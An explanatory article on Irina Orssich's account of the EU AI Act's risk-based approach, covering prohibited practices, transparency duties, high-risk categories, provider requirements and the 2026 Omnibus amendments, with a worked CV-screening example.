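# Irina Orssich on the EU AI Act's risk-based approach and high-risk categories

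## Who is Irina Orssich, and why does she say the EU regulates uses of AI and not the technology?

Irina Orssich is a German lawyer who works on artificial intelligence (AI) policy at the European Commission, the European Union's executive body. She helped prepare and negotiate the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and has explained it to audiences inside and outside Europe since 2021. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets rules for each use of AI according to the risk it poses, ranging from a ban to no new duties, which Commission officials call the risk-based approach. Orssich describes this as a decision to regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself.

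Orssich studied law in Freiburg and European law in Saarbrücken, and passed the second state examination, which qualifies German lawyers to practise, in Berlin, according to Knowledge4Innovation's speaker profile, *Irina Orssich*. In earlier posts she advised on competition law and state aid (the rules on government subsidies to companies) and worked on audiovisual and regional policy, according to ITIF's profile, *Irina Orssich*. Her AI work is at DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. In June 2021 she was its team leader for AI and coordinated national AI strategies with the member states. A year later she was head of sector for AI policy, a title also given in the OECD's undated profile, *Irina Orssich*. The introduction to *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025), a conference volume published by Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, also places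 her at the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Act. This is compatible with her working at DG CONNECT, because the AI Office is one of its directorates, as a presentation by Ulbrich (2024) shows.

Orssich was one of several officials behind the law, and she was involved at both the start and the end. Her colleague Gabriele Mazzini led the drafting, according to the business-school magazine IESE Insight. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, spoke after Orssich at the Trier conference that led to the 2025 volume. Bryson counted her among the "heroes in the room" for the last 37 hours of negotiation, but she was complimenting a fellow speaker and did not describe what Orssich did there.

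### How the Act came about

The European Commission drafts the proposal for an EU law of this kind. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the national governments, must then agree on the text. Mazzini, whose talk appears in Diplo's *Unpacking the EU AI Act* (2024), compared them to the two chambers of one legislature. Each settles its own position, and the two then negotiate in meetings with the Commission, known as trilogues. Once the law is in force, national authorities do most of the enforcement, while the Commission issues guidance and fills in details. The Commission published an AI strategy in April 2018 and a white paper in February 2020, which drew more than 1,500 responses. It proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. Orssich warned that summer that the outcome "might be something very different" from the proposal. The negotiators reached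 a deal in December 2023.

Orssich and her colleagues draw the Act's four tiers as a pyramid. The top tier contains practices the Act bans, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour. The second contains high-risk systems, such as recruitment software or medical devices, which a company may sell only if they meet set requirements and pass a check. The third contains systems such as chatbots, where people have a right to know they are dealing with a machine. The bottom tier is the broadest and contains everything else, including software that recommends books or films, for which the Act adds no obligations. The tiers can overlap, so a chatbot that screens job applicants could be subject to two sets of requirements.

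### Four records of her explanations

The earliest record is an online lecture Orssich gave for TU Wien on 8 June 2021, which the university's *The New EU Proposal for AI Regulation* (2021) announced as a contribution to public debate. Her slides, Orssich (2021), show the pyramid with brief labels. Mazzini (2021), in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, had shown a pyramid with identical text six weeks earlier. Both officials were probably working from a shared Commission deck, so the slides are a poor guide to her own choice of words.

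Orssich explains her reasoning most clearly in a conversation of 17 June 2021 with Philippe Lorenz of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a Berlin think tank. SNV's *Transcript of the Background Discussion "Shaping the future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2021) gives the whole exchange, lightly edited and with some mishearings. For example, it quotes her asking listeners to imagine the regulation "as a permit", but she then describes a wide bottom layer with narrower ones above it, so the word was clearly "pyramid".

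The third record needs more caution. On 9 June 2022 Orssich spoke by video to a commission of jurists that was helping the Brazilian Senate write its own AI law. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the official record, preserves only the live interpretation into Portuguese, and the interpreter struggled. Biometric systems become "metric" ones, and Orssich seems to call for a ban on military AI, then immediately explains that the proposal leaves military AI out of its scope. The Senate also holds an unsigned slide deck, European Commission's *A European approach to Artificial Intelligence*, that closely follows the order of her talk. Her statement can be paraphrased where the slides support it.

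The last of the four records is a chapter of about three pages in the Trier volume, and it is the only one that describes the adopted version of the law. According to a footnote, the views are Orssich's own and not the Commission's, though the chapter stays close to the official account.

The numbering changed between the proposal and the final Act. Annex I of the proposal listed the techniques that counted as AI. The legislators dropped that list, and the proposal's Annex II, which names the EU's product-safety laws, became Annex I. Annex III, the list of sensitive fields and uses, kept its number. The transparency duties moved from Article 52 to Article 50. In her chapter, Orssich cites Annexes I and III when she explains high-risk systems, but mistakenly cites "Annex II" when she dates the rules for AI in regulated products. The date she gives, 2 August 2027, is also out of date, because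 the AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, postponed the high-risk rules. Anderl and Ciarnau (2026) list the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products.

### Her case for regulating uses

Lorenz opened by asking why the EU needed to govern AI. Orssich said the Commission wanted European citizens and companies to use AI, and for that "people need to trust it". Many people didn't, and she attributed some of their fear to science fiction and some to reasonable questions about what would happen to their data and whether a system would discriminate against them. A legal framework was therefore part of the effort to spread AI. Orssich called trust and excellence "two sides of the same coin", and on the day the Commission proposed the Act, it also adopted a plan with the member states for research, skills and investment.

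Other Commission officials make the same argument. Juha Heikkilä, the Commission's adviser for AI, called trust "the sine qua non for uptake" in remarks that ITU's *AI Governance Day* reproduces, and Nikolay (2024) told an audience of notaries that trust was the deciding reason the Commission proposed the Act. The claim is empirical, but Orssich offered no evidence that distrust was holding AI back or that regulation would cure that distrust. The claim also doesn't favour a narrow law over a broad one, since a nervous public might find rules for all AI even more reassuring.

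She narrows this by pointing out that existing law already applied to AI. The EU has a Charter of Fundamental Rights with an article on data protection, and rules on consumer protection, discrimination and product safety. These "apply to AI, like they apply for anything else", she told Lorenz. An employer who rejects women because they are women breaks the law whether a manager or a program made the choice. In Brazil, she compared the body of law to a jigsaw puzzle in which the new act had to fit without displacing the existing pieces.

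Orssich says a new law is needed because some features of AI make the existing rules hard to apply. The slides in the Senate's files list five: complexity, opacity, unpredictability, autonomy and data. In the Portuguese record, Orssich says that these features help with the existing rules, but the slide has the opposite claim, and only the slide's version makes sense as an argument. For example, discrimination law protects a rejected job applicant who suspects bias, but if nobody can reconstruct how the program ranked her, or what data its makers trained it on, she has little evidence to bring to court.

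A member of the SNV audience put nearly this case to Orssich and asked who would carry the burden of proof. She replied that the ordinary discrimination rules would still govern the claim, but the proposal would make more evidence available. Makers of high-risk systems would have to keep logs and documentation, and after a complaint the authorities that had assessed the system would pass this material to the equality body or the court. This is the most concrete part of her argument, but she overstated the authorities' role. Under the proposal, the makers of most stand-alone high-risk systems would assess the systems themselves, so the company would hold the records at first.

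If the general law is sound and only certain features of AI obstruct it, new rules belong only where that obstruction could do serious damage, which for Orssich means uses that threaten people's safety or fundamental rights. "We decided not to regulate an entire technology", she told Lorenz, adding that the Commission had chosen use cases instead. The Brazilian record also has her refusing to regulate *toda a tecnologia*, all of the technology. Even within a sensitive field such as employment or education, the proposal covered only listed uses. Her 2025 chapter states that the rules should be proportionate to the risks and "not go beyond what is necessary".

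Biometrics, which she called her favourite example, shows how regulating uses works in practice. One slide in the Brazilian deck places biometric systems in all four tiers of the 2021 proposal, depending on their use. Software that checks whether a person is who they claim to be fell in the bottom tier. Anyone using a system to guess people's emotions or sort them into categories had to tell them. Identifying people at a distance was high-risk, and the proposal banned police from doing it live in public places, with exceptions. A law aimed at the technology would have had to treat a phone's face lock and a camera network alike, or distinguish them by use.

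The technology still matters in one respect, because the Act does not apply to software that is not an "AI system", whatever its use. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised this issue at the same Brazilian hearing. He imagined two systems that always make identical decisions, one using AI methods and the other perhaps a simple table, and asked whether the law should cover only the first. Orssich could answer that a court can read a table but often cannot read a trained model, which is a fair reason for the distinction but depends on the technology rather than its use.

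### The models that do not fit the pyramid

The proposal that Orssich explained in 2021 and 2022 had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks and are the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Mazzini told the Diplo audience that ChatGPT's arrival in late 2022 persuaded both Parliament and Council that the Act had to deal with these models. He said the new rules did not fit the risk-based pyramid, and that people who tried to draw them in had to add another dimension. In the same talk, he repeated the Commission's line that "we don't want to regulate the technology as such".

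Under the final Act, all companies that provide these models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. They must also draw up technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, although open-source models are largely exempt from the documentation requirement. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic), and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

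Orssich's 2025 chapter describes this as a "two tiered approach", with light transparency duties for every model and risk management for "very capable and impactful" ones. Codes of practice, drafted with industry and experts, would spell out the details, and an alert system would let the authorities step in quickly as risks appeared. She adds that international discussions, including the G7's principles and code of conduct, informed the approach. She lists the rules for models as one part of the risk-based approach, between chatbots and the many unregulated systems, and does not remark that they differ in kind from the other items. A slide by Wahal (2025) for the AI Office more clearly separates the rules for powerful models from the "risk-based rules for AI systems". Enforcement is divided the same way, with national authorities supervising systems and the Commission supervising models.

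Some legal scholars go further than Mazzini and argue that the rules for models contradict a risk-based approach altogether. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and both depend on who is using a system and for what. A general-purpose model, by definition, has no particular use. For these models the Act relies on "systemic risk", which covers broad effects on public health, security, rights or society as a whole, and nobody can estimate the probability of those effects in the ordinary way. The threshold for systemic risk is based on how much computing went into building a model, but a smaller model may be just as dangerous.

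This objection is too strong when applied to the basic duties. As the European Commission explains in its guidance, documentation lets companies further down the chain build a model into their own systems and meet their own obligations. A firm that sells a recruitment tool built on someone else's model cannot answer for the tool if the model's maker tells it nothing, so these duties support the rules on uses. The duties for systemic risk have no such connection, because they bind a provider before anyone has settled on a use and would bind it even if no high-risk system ever contained the model. In that part of the Act, the EU does regulate a technology, according to how capable it is. Orssich's 2021 statement was accurate for the proposal at the time and still describes the rules for AI systems, but it no longer describes the whole law.

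## Which uses does she say are banned, which must be disclosed, and which are left alone?

In 2021 Orssich presented a proposal that would ban four uses of AI, require disclosure for a few others and leave the large remainder alone. The list of bans has changed most since then. The 2024 Act doubled it, and the AI Omnibus lengthened it again, partly by banning uses that companies originally only had to disclose.

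### The four bans in the 2021 proposal

In her Vienna slides, Orssich (2021) gave one example for each ban. The first ban was on subliminal manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm, such as an inaudible sound in truck cabs that pushes drivers to drive longer than is healthy or safe, with AI finding the frequency that affects them most. The second was on exploiting children or people with mental disabilities in ways that cause physical or psychological harm. Her example was a talking doll that leads a child into increasingly dangerous dares, presented as a game. The third was on social scoring, such as a system that identifies children in need of social care based on trivial or irrelevant behaviour by their parents, like a divorce or a missed doctor's appointment. The fourth was on remote biometric identification by police in public places, such as software that checks every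 face on camera, live, against a database to find a terrorist.

In the truck example, the first ban applied only if the technique worked without the driver noticing, changed his behaviour and risked harming someone's body or mind. ALLAI's *AIA in-depth #2*, an analysis by a Dutch AI policy organisation, concluded that the rules on manipulation would reach only "a very rare and narrow set of practices". An app that pressures adults into overspending would probably have escaped the ban, because users can perceive the pressure and the loss is financial. The ban on social scoring was also narrower than its label on the slide, "general purpose social scoring", because it applied only to public authorities and those acting for them. It would have stopped a child-welfare office, but not a private insurer, from scoring parents this way.

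The police ban had three exceptions: searching for victims of crime, averting threats to life or terrorist threats, and pursuing serious crimes on the list used for the European Arrest Warrant, the EU's procedure for handing over suspects between countries. A court or an independent administrative body had to authorise the use in advance. Orssich's example of the terrorist is an odd illustration of the ban, because police could have obtained permission to find one. The proposal would have stopped them from scanning crowds routinely or for minor offences. It also left much face recognition alone. Police could still search recorded footage, and the slides mention no new rules for other users beyond existing data protection law.

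Purely military AI does not belong in any tier. The proposal excluded systems used only by the armed forces because national security lies outside the EU's remit, although Senado Federal's record appears to contain a call for a ban. The proposal did not ban autonomous weapons or apply the high-risk requirements to them, so any limits had to come from national or international law. The final Act keeps this exclusion and extends it to defence and national security. The exclusion covers only systems used exclusively for these purposes, so if an army shares a surveillance system with the ordinary police, the Act applies to the police work.

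### Uses that people must know about

Orssich told Lorenz that for the third tier it was important "that you know that you're dealing with such a system". She named chatbots, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation, which uses people's faces or other bodily data to sort them into groups, for example by age or ethnicity. Her slides add deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), which the person using the system would have to label. A chatbot needed no notice if it was already obvious that it was a machine, and a deepfake needed no label where the public interest or a fundamental right, such as free expression, required leaving it off.

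In her 2025 chapter, published by Raue and colleagues, Orssich explains that disclosure lets people "take informed decisions". This works best when they have a real choice. A shopper who reads that cameras are analysing her mood can go to another shop, but an employee who reads the same notice at work usually has to stay. The disclosure duty doesn't give either of them a right to refuse.

Orssich told Lorenz that informing people was "the only requirement" for these systems. In Brazil a year later, she added an exception for tools that were also high-risk. For example, she listed lie detectors among the high-risk police uses. Under the proposal, a lie detector that inferred a suspect's emotions would have had to meet the high-risk requirements, and the police would also have had to tell the suspect about it. The slides mark the tiers as "not mutually exclusive" for this reason. A company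 therefore has to check its product against every list, even though the pyramid seems to give each system only one place.

### Uses the Act leaves alone

Lorenz suggested a program that recommends jeans as an example of the bottom tier. Orssich agreed and added systems that recommend books, music or films, because people can choose whether to use them. She said of such systems that "there's always a risk in life, but no serious risk". Companies or chambers of commerce could write voluntary codes of conduct for them. According to her slides, these codes would encourage makers of low-risk systems to adopt some of the high-risk requirements. The final Act keeps the idea in Article 95.

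Orssich has consistently described this tier as by far the largest, with a "big majority" of uses in Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's 2021 transcript and the "vast majority" of AI systems in her 2025 chapter. She gives no figures in any of the four records and does not explain how she counts. Her slide on the lower tiers is titled "Most AI systems will not be high-risk", a weaker claim that would be true even if many systems had disclosure duties. The stronger claim is plausible if it refers to the number of products, since so much AI sorts email, plans deliveries or runs inside games. It is less certain if it refers to the number of people affected, because popular chatbots and image generators have disclosure duties.

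"Left alone" also refers only to the AI Act. As Orssich says, data protection and consumer law still apply to a film recommender. But she slightly overstates her case when she says these systems carry no additional obligations under the Act. Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 has required every company that provides AI systems or uses them professionally to attend to its staff's AI literacy, meaning their ability to understand and use AI sensibly. Companies originally had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. Since the Omnibus, they have had to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. Anderl and Ciarnau (2026), in *Hochrisiko-KI in der Bonitätsbewertung, HR, Biometrie und kritischen Infrastruktur*, call this a considerable weakening of a central provision. The duty is still legally binding, and it applies to makers of film recommenders.

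### One technology in all four tiers

The biometrics slide in the European Commission's deck for Brazil shows how the tiers divided a single technology in 2021. The slide places authentication, also called verification, in the bottom tier. The software compares one face with one stored template to confirm a claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. The same tier includes "closed set identification" in a controlled environment, such as an office gate that identifies an employee from among enrolled staff.

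A company that points a similar camera at customers to guess their emotions has to tell them. The third case is remote biometric identification, which often happens without people's knowledge. On the slide, all such systems are high-risk, whether they work live or on recordings and whoever operates them. The last case is police use of such a system live in a public place, which is banned unless one of the exceptions applies.

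The face-matching software in the first, third and fourth cases could be almost identical. The cases differ in how many people it examines, whether those people have agreed to take part and what the operator can do to them. Face matching therefore suits Orssich's approach of regulating uses, but emotion recognition fits it less well. The slide puts all emotion recognition in the disclosure tier, whether an advertiser, a teacher or an employer is watching, although their power over the person on camera differs greatly. The legislators later drew that distinction.

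### What has changed since 2021

The final Act contains eight bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and added two more, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

| Practice | 2021 proposal | Law in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Ban on subliminal techniques that cause physical or psychological harm | Ban also covers deceptive techniques and other significant harm |
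| Exploiting vulnerable people | Ban where the weakness comes from age or disability | Ban also covers a person's social or economic situation |
| Social scoring | Ban for public authorities | Ban for everyone |
| Live remote identification by police in public | Ban with exceptions | Ban with somewhat narrower exceptions |
| Predicting crime solely from a person's profile or personality | High-risk | Ban |
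| Building face databases by untargeted scraping of images | No specific rule | Ban |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Disclosure | Ban, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Inferring traits such as race or sexual orientation from biometric data | Disclosure | Ban |
| Sexualised deepfakes of real people without consent | Label | Ban |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material | No specific rule | Ban |

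In November 2021 a compromise text from the Council of the European Union extended the ban on social scoring to private actors, and the final Act does not limit it to public bodies. The Act prohibits scores that lead to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. An insurer that penalised parents for a divorce could now be in breach. A bank that assesses a borrower from relevant financial records would normally not breach the ban, although its credit-scoring system counts as high-risk.

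The Act's preamble justifies the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education by citing doubts about the science and the imbalance of power in those settings. According to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, the law firm CMS's summary of the Commission's non-binding guidance, a call centre may use voice analysis to track its customers' emotions but not those of its staff. The ban does not cover software that detects a pilot's fatigue, because fatigue is a physical state, or software that infers emotions from written text, because text is not biometric data. These fine distinctions give some support to Patricia García Majado, a legal researcher at the University of Oviedo, who argues in the Trier volume that the bans are vague and have many exceptions.

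Elsewhere, emotion recognition is now high-risk, and the duty to inform people remains. Anderl and Ciarnau give the example of software that reads viewers' reactions to advertising videos. The high-risk requirements have been postponed and do not apply yet, so the advertiser's main duty under the Act is still to inform people, as Orssich described in 2021.

Some deepfakes have also moved from disclosure to prohibition. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI that generates or alters realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A company breaks the rule if it sells a system intended for this purpose, such as a "nudification" app. It also breaks the rule if it sells a general image generator with which users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major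 technical changes, and it has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this, such as filtering outputs or training the model to refuse. Professional users break the rule only if they use a system for the prohibited purpose. The ban does not cover cartoons or edits that leave unchanged how exposed the person is, such as a new background.

The rule for general image generators fits awkwardly with Orssich's account of regulating uses, because a provider can breach it before anyone misuses its product. But the rule still targets one specific harm, and the preamble states that it should not prevent companies from developing the underlying technical capability. Anderl and Ciarnau point out that general personality rights already protected people against such images. The ban also lets authorities act against the product itself, where a victim might otherwise have to pursue whoever made each picture.

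The disclosure duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, a general date that the Omnibus left in place. The final Act also requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can read, so that others can detect it as artificial. Orssich mentions this addition in her 2025 chapter. Of these disclosure duties, the Omnibus delayed only marking, and only for systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, whose providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The final Act's exception for deepfakes in art and satire is narrower than the one on her slides, because the creator must still disclose the fake but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work.

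The Commission has published guidelines to help companies comply, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an overview by the law firm COBALT. Under the amended Article 50, the Commission assesses whether following such a code is enough to meet the marking and labelling duties. If it finds a code inadequate, it can set common rules.

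## What makes an AI system high-risk, and what must its provider do?

Orssich calls the rules for high-risk systems the core of the Act. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs a safety check, or if its maker intends it for one of the uses in Annex III.

### Products that already need a safety check

Orssich explained the product route to Lorenz using cars as an example. A manufacturer has to show that a new car is safe before selling it, and "the same should happen to AI". Where a safety test already existed, the AI requirements would become part of it. The maker of a surgical robot would therefore go through one procedure with extra questions about the software, instead of two.

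This route has two conditions. The AI must be a safety component of the product or the product itself, as with software that diagnoses disease from scans. EU law must also require an outside body to check that product. Many simple medical devices don't meet the second condition because their makers may certify the devices themselves. Orssich's Vienna slides give medical devices and machinery as examples, and the EU's laws on toys and lifts are on the same list.

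The car was a poor example because neither the proposal nor the final Act applies the high-risk requirements to cars directly. Cars, aircraft, trains and ships have their own approval laws, and the EU is supposed to add the AI requirements to those laws over time. The Omnibus also moved machinery into this group to avoid overlapping rules. The Commission must now add matching AI requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Of the two products on her slides, only medical devices are still directly subject to the Act's requirements.

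The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of "safety component". As amended by the European Parliament and Council, the term covers AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, and AI whose failure would endanger them. Software that only adds convenience or efficiency does not count. In a lift, a system that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, but one that predicts which floor to wait on normally would not.

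### Eight fields and the uses within them

Annex III covers what Orssich calls "standalone" software, which had no such safety check before. It lists eight fields, and she gave examples for most of them.

| Field | Her examples in 2021 | Other uses in the final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Face recognition in city streets | Emotion recognition, where the Act does not ban it |
| Critical infrastructure | Water, gas, transport, electricity | Safety components of digital infrastructure |
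| Education and vocational training | University admission, exam scoring | Detecting cheating in tests |
| Employment | Recruitment, managing staff | Targeting job advertisements |
| Essential private and public services | Credit scoring, access to social services | Pricing life and health insurance |
| Law enforcement | Risk analysis, profiling, lie detectors | Judging the reliability of evidence |
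| Migration, asylum and border control | None | Examining asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | None | Helping judges research and interpret the law |

Her most important point about this list, which she made to Lorenz, is that a field "could be risky" but the proposal covered only individual uses within it. In employment, for example, software that ranks applicants is on the list, but software that books rooms for their interviews is not. A company therefore has to classify its product by comparing the product's intended purpose with the wording of each use, not by the industry it sells to.

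A listed use can still be broad. A member of the SNV audience asked whether "education" meant schools, universities or vocational training, and whether the rules covered only admission tests. Orssich replied that they covered "whatever is an education system" and applied to both admission and the assessment of pupils and students. The final Act confirms this reading, because its education entries refer to institutions "at all levels". A program that marks primary school tests can therefore be high-risk, as can one that selects medical students.

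Orssich wanted the Commission to be able to update the list of high-risk uses because AI changes quickly and "there might be things we just don't think of today". The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal measure that it adopts under powers in the main law. It must show that a new use poses at least as much risk as those already on the list. Parliament and Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. The proposal let the Commission only add uses, while the final Act also lets it change or remove them. In both versions a new use must belong to one of the eight fields, so adding a ninth field would need ordinary legislation.

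### When a listed use is not high-risk

In the proposal that Orssich explained in 2021, every system intended for a listed use was high-risk. The legislators later added an exemption, Article 6(3), for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. It covers AI that does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improves work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the language of a report
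- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment, for example by translating the file.

The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, meaning that they process personal data to evaluate things like someone's work performance, reliability or behaviour. Many of the systems that worry people most therefore don't qualify for it, including most software that scores applicants or borrowers.

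The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system, show the documentation to the authorities on request and register the system in a public database. Under the Omnibus, the provider must still register the system and name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to publish a summary of its grounds. Outsiders can therefore see that a company has claimed an exemption, but will find it harder to judge whether the claim is sound. Orssich does not mention the exemption in her 2025 chapter, although it means that a listed use alone no longer makes a system high-risk.

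The European Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) did not appear until 19 May. They give practical examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. The first part, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance company Secure Privacy. No final version appears to have come out by early December.

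### The requirements

The requirements for high-risk systems have changed less than most of the Act. According to Orssich's slides, they all depend on the system's intended purpose and are part of a continuing risk management process. The provider identifies what could go wrong, reduces the risks and repeats this throughout the system's life.

She began with data, because poor data can lead to discrimination. A recruitment tool trained on a company's past hiring may learn to prefer men if the company mostly hired men. The Act requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. In the volume by Raue and colleagues, the legal researchers Lea Ossmann-Magiera and Lisa Markschies consider this duty crucial but doubt that anyone yet knows how far it will solve the problem of biased data. A company can't easily test for ethnic bias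 without knowing people's ethnicity, so the Act lets providers use such sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The Omnibus extended this permission to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk.

Documentation describes how the provider built and tested the system, while logs record what happens when it runs. According to Orssich, these records would help a person who suspects discrimination.

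The provider must also give the system's user clear information. Orssich compared this to the leaflet that comes with pills, which lists what the medicine is for and when not to take it. The instructions for an AI system must similarly describe its purpose, accuracy and known risks. But a patient reads the leaflet about her own medicine, while the "user" in the proposal was the bank or employer operating the system, and the applicant being scored would not have received the instructions. The final Act partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

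Orssich explained that human oversight has to suit the system. In recruitment or credit scoring, somebody can check the result before it takes effect. A self-driving car can't depend on this kind of oversight, she said, because of a delay of "at least 10 to 15 seconds". She seems to have meant the time a passenger needs to take back control, by which point the accident has already happened. Most of the car's safety must therefore come from its design. Even when there is time for a check, it may achieve little if a busy loan officer approves whatever the software suggests. Tristan Radtke, another contributor to the Trier volume, concludes that oversight will depend on whether people have effective tools for it in practice.

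The last group of requirements covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The system must perform well enough for its purpose, cope with errors and unusual inputs, and resist attempts to manipulate it.

### The check before sale

A conformity assessment checks whether the system meets these requirements. According to the European Commission's slides for Brazil, an outside body checks AI in regulated products, while providers check their own stand-alone systems, except in biometrics. Providers of recruitment, exam and credit-scoring software assess their own systems, although Orssich's comparisons with cars can suggest that an inspector examines every high-risk system. In the Trier volume, David Restrepo Amariles and Aurore Troussel say that this reliance on self-assessment offers flexibility but risks inconsistent enforcement.

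The Omnibus makes clear that a product containing AI does not always need an outside check. If product law lets a manufacturer assess its own product because it has followed harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still do so, provided it has also followed standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

Orssich told Lorenz that standards are the way to make compliance manageable. A requirement such as "sufficiently representative" data is hard to apply, and standards would turn it into concrete technical instructions so that companies "don't need to look into some abstract wording". Companies would help write the standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

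These standards are very late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. Until those are published, companies have to work from the abstract wording that Orssich wanted to spare them.

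Orssich also promised a European database that everyone could consult, with "a minimum level of transparency". She described it as covering all systems that had undergone the assessment, but only stand-alone systems have to be registered, so AI in medical devices does not appear there under this rule. The final Act also keeps entries for police, migration and border uses in a section closed to the public, and entries for critical infrastructure in national registers.

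### One check or many?

Lorenz asked what the Commission had learned from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which had applied for three years. Orssich declined to discuss the GDPR in general but explained how the proposal differed from it. In her example, a face recognition system for the streets of every German city would need one conformity assessment for the whole European market. Under the GDPR, each deployment would need its own impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people's data and rights) and sometimes approval from the data protection authority. The AI rules should therefore be "much slimmer than GDPR", she said.

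The comparison fits the provider, who can sell the same product in 27 countries after one check. It is less helpful for the city, which would still need a data protection assessment because the AI Act does not replace the GDPR, though one assessment can cover several similar deployments. The proposal also banned most live use by police.

The final Act weakens the contrast further by requiring some deployers to do an assessment much like the GDPR's. Under Article 27, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain banks and insurers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems. The Omnibus lets them reuse relevant parts of their data protection assessment, which reduces duplication, but these deployers still have two legal duties.

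### The burden on small firms

Lorenz also worried that documentation, logging and risk assessment would overwhelm small companies but not large ones. Orssich said the Commission did not want rules that only companies with "an army of lawyers" could follow. But she would not exempt small firms, because "what they're doing has the same risk". This reason is convincing, since a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether the faulty software came from a start-up or a multinational.

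Her other argument, that the rules were slim and small firms would get help, has held up less well. That help was to include regulatory sandboxes, where a company tests its AI together with the regulator. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council concede that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected", and blame late standards and late preparation by national authorities. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, six years after she offered sandboxes as reassurance.

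The Omnibus makes compliance easier without creating the exemption Orssich rejected. Small and medium-sized firms, and companies one size larger, may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Many small firms may also simplify parts of their quality management, which only the very smallest could do before. All these firms must still meet the substantive requirements, including those on data and human oversight, so the cost of meeting them will remain even when the paperwork is shorter.

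### Software that changes after the check

Another listener asked what a single check was worth when software changes constantly. Orssich said that a significant change, especially to the system's purpose, would require a second assessment. For systems that continue to learn, the provider could plan for a range of developments and include them in the first assessment, so that it would not have to repeat the procedure every week.

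The final Act follows this approach. A system needs a new assessment if a change was not foreseen in the first one and either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This rule works well for clear cases, such as turning a tool that trains pilots into one that selects them, but less well for gradual change. A series of small updates can shift a system's behaviour even if no single update looks significant, and for most stand-alone systems the provider decides when a change matters. The other safeguards are the logs, the provider's duty to monitor the system after sale and the authorities' power to investigate.

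An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants can also become the provider of a high-risk system and take on all the duties of one. The Omnibus requires the chatbot's original provider to help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

### The new dates

The official text of the Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, confirms the new dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products. These are sixteen months and one year later than the dates in Orssich's 2025 chapter. The legislators delayed the dates mainly because standards were missing and the appointment of national authorities was slow.

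A provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes.

### Example: a CV-screening tool

Suppose a software company in Lyon builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and plans to start selling it in January 2028. Annex III lists AI that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, which includes this tool. The company cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption because the tool evaluates people from their personal data, which is profiling. If the tool only converted CVs into a common format, it might qualify for the exemption as performing a narrow procedural task.

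The company then examines its training data and discovers that the tool gives lower scores to people with career breaks, many of them mothers. It corrects this, tests the correction and records both steps. It adds logging, writes instructions that explain where the tool is unreliable, and designs the screen so that a recruiter can see why an applicant ranks low and overrule the ranking. It also sets up a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the tool after it is sold.

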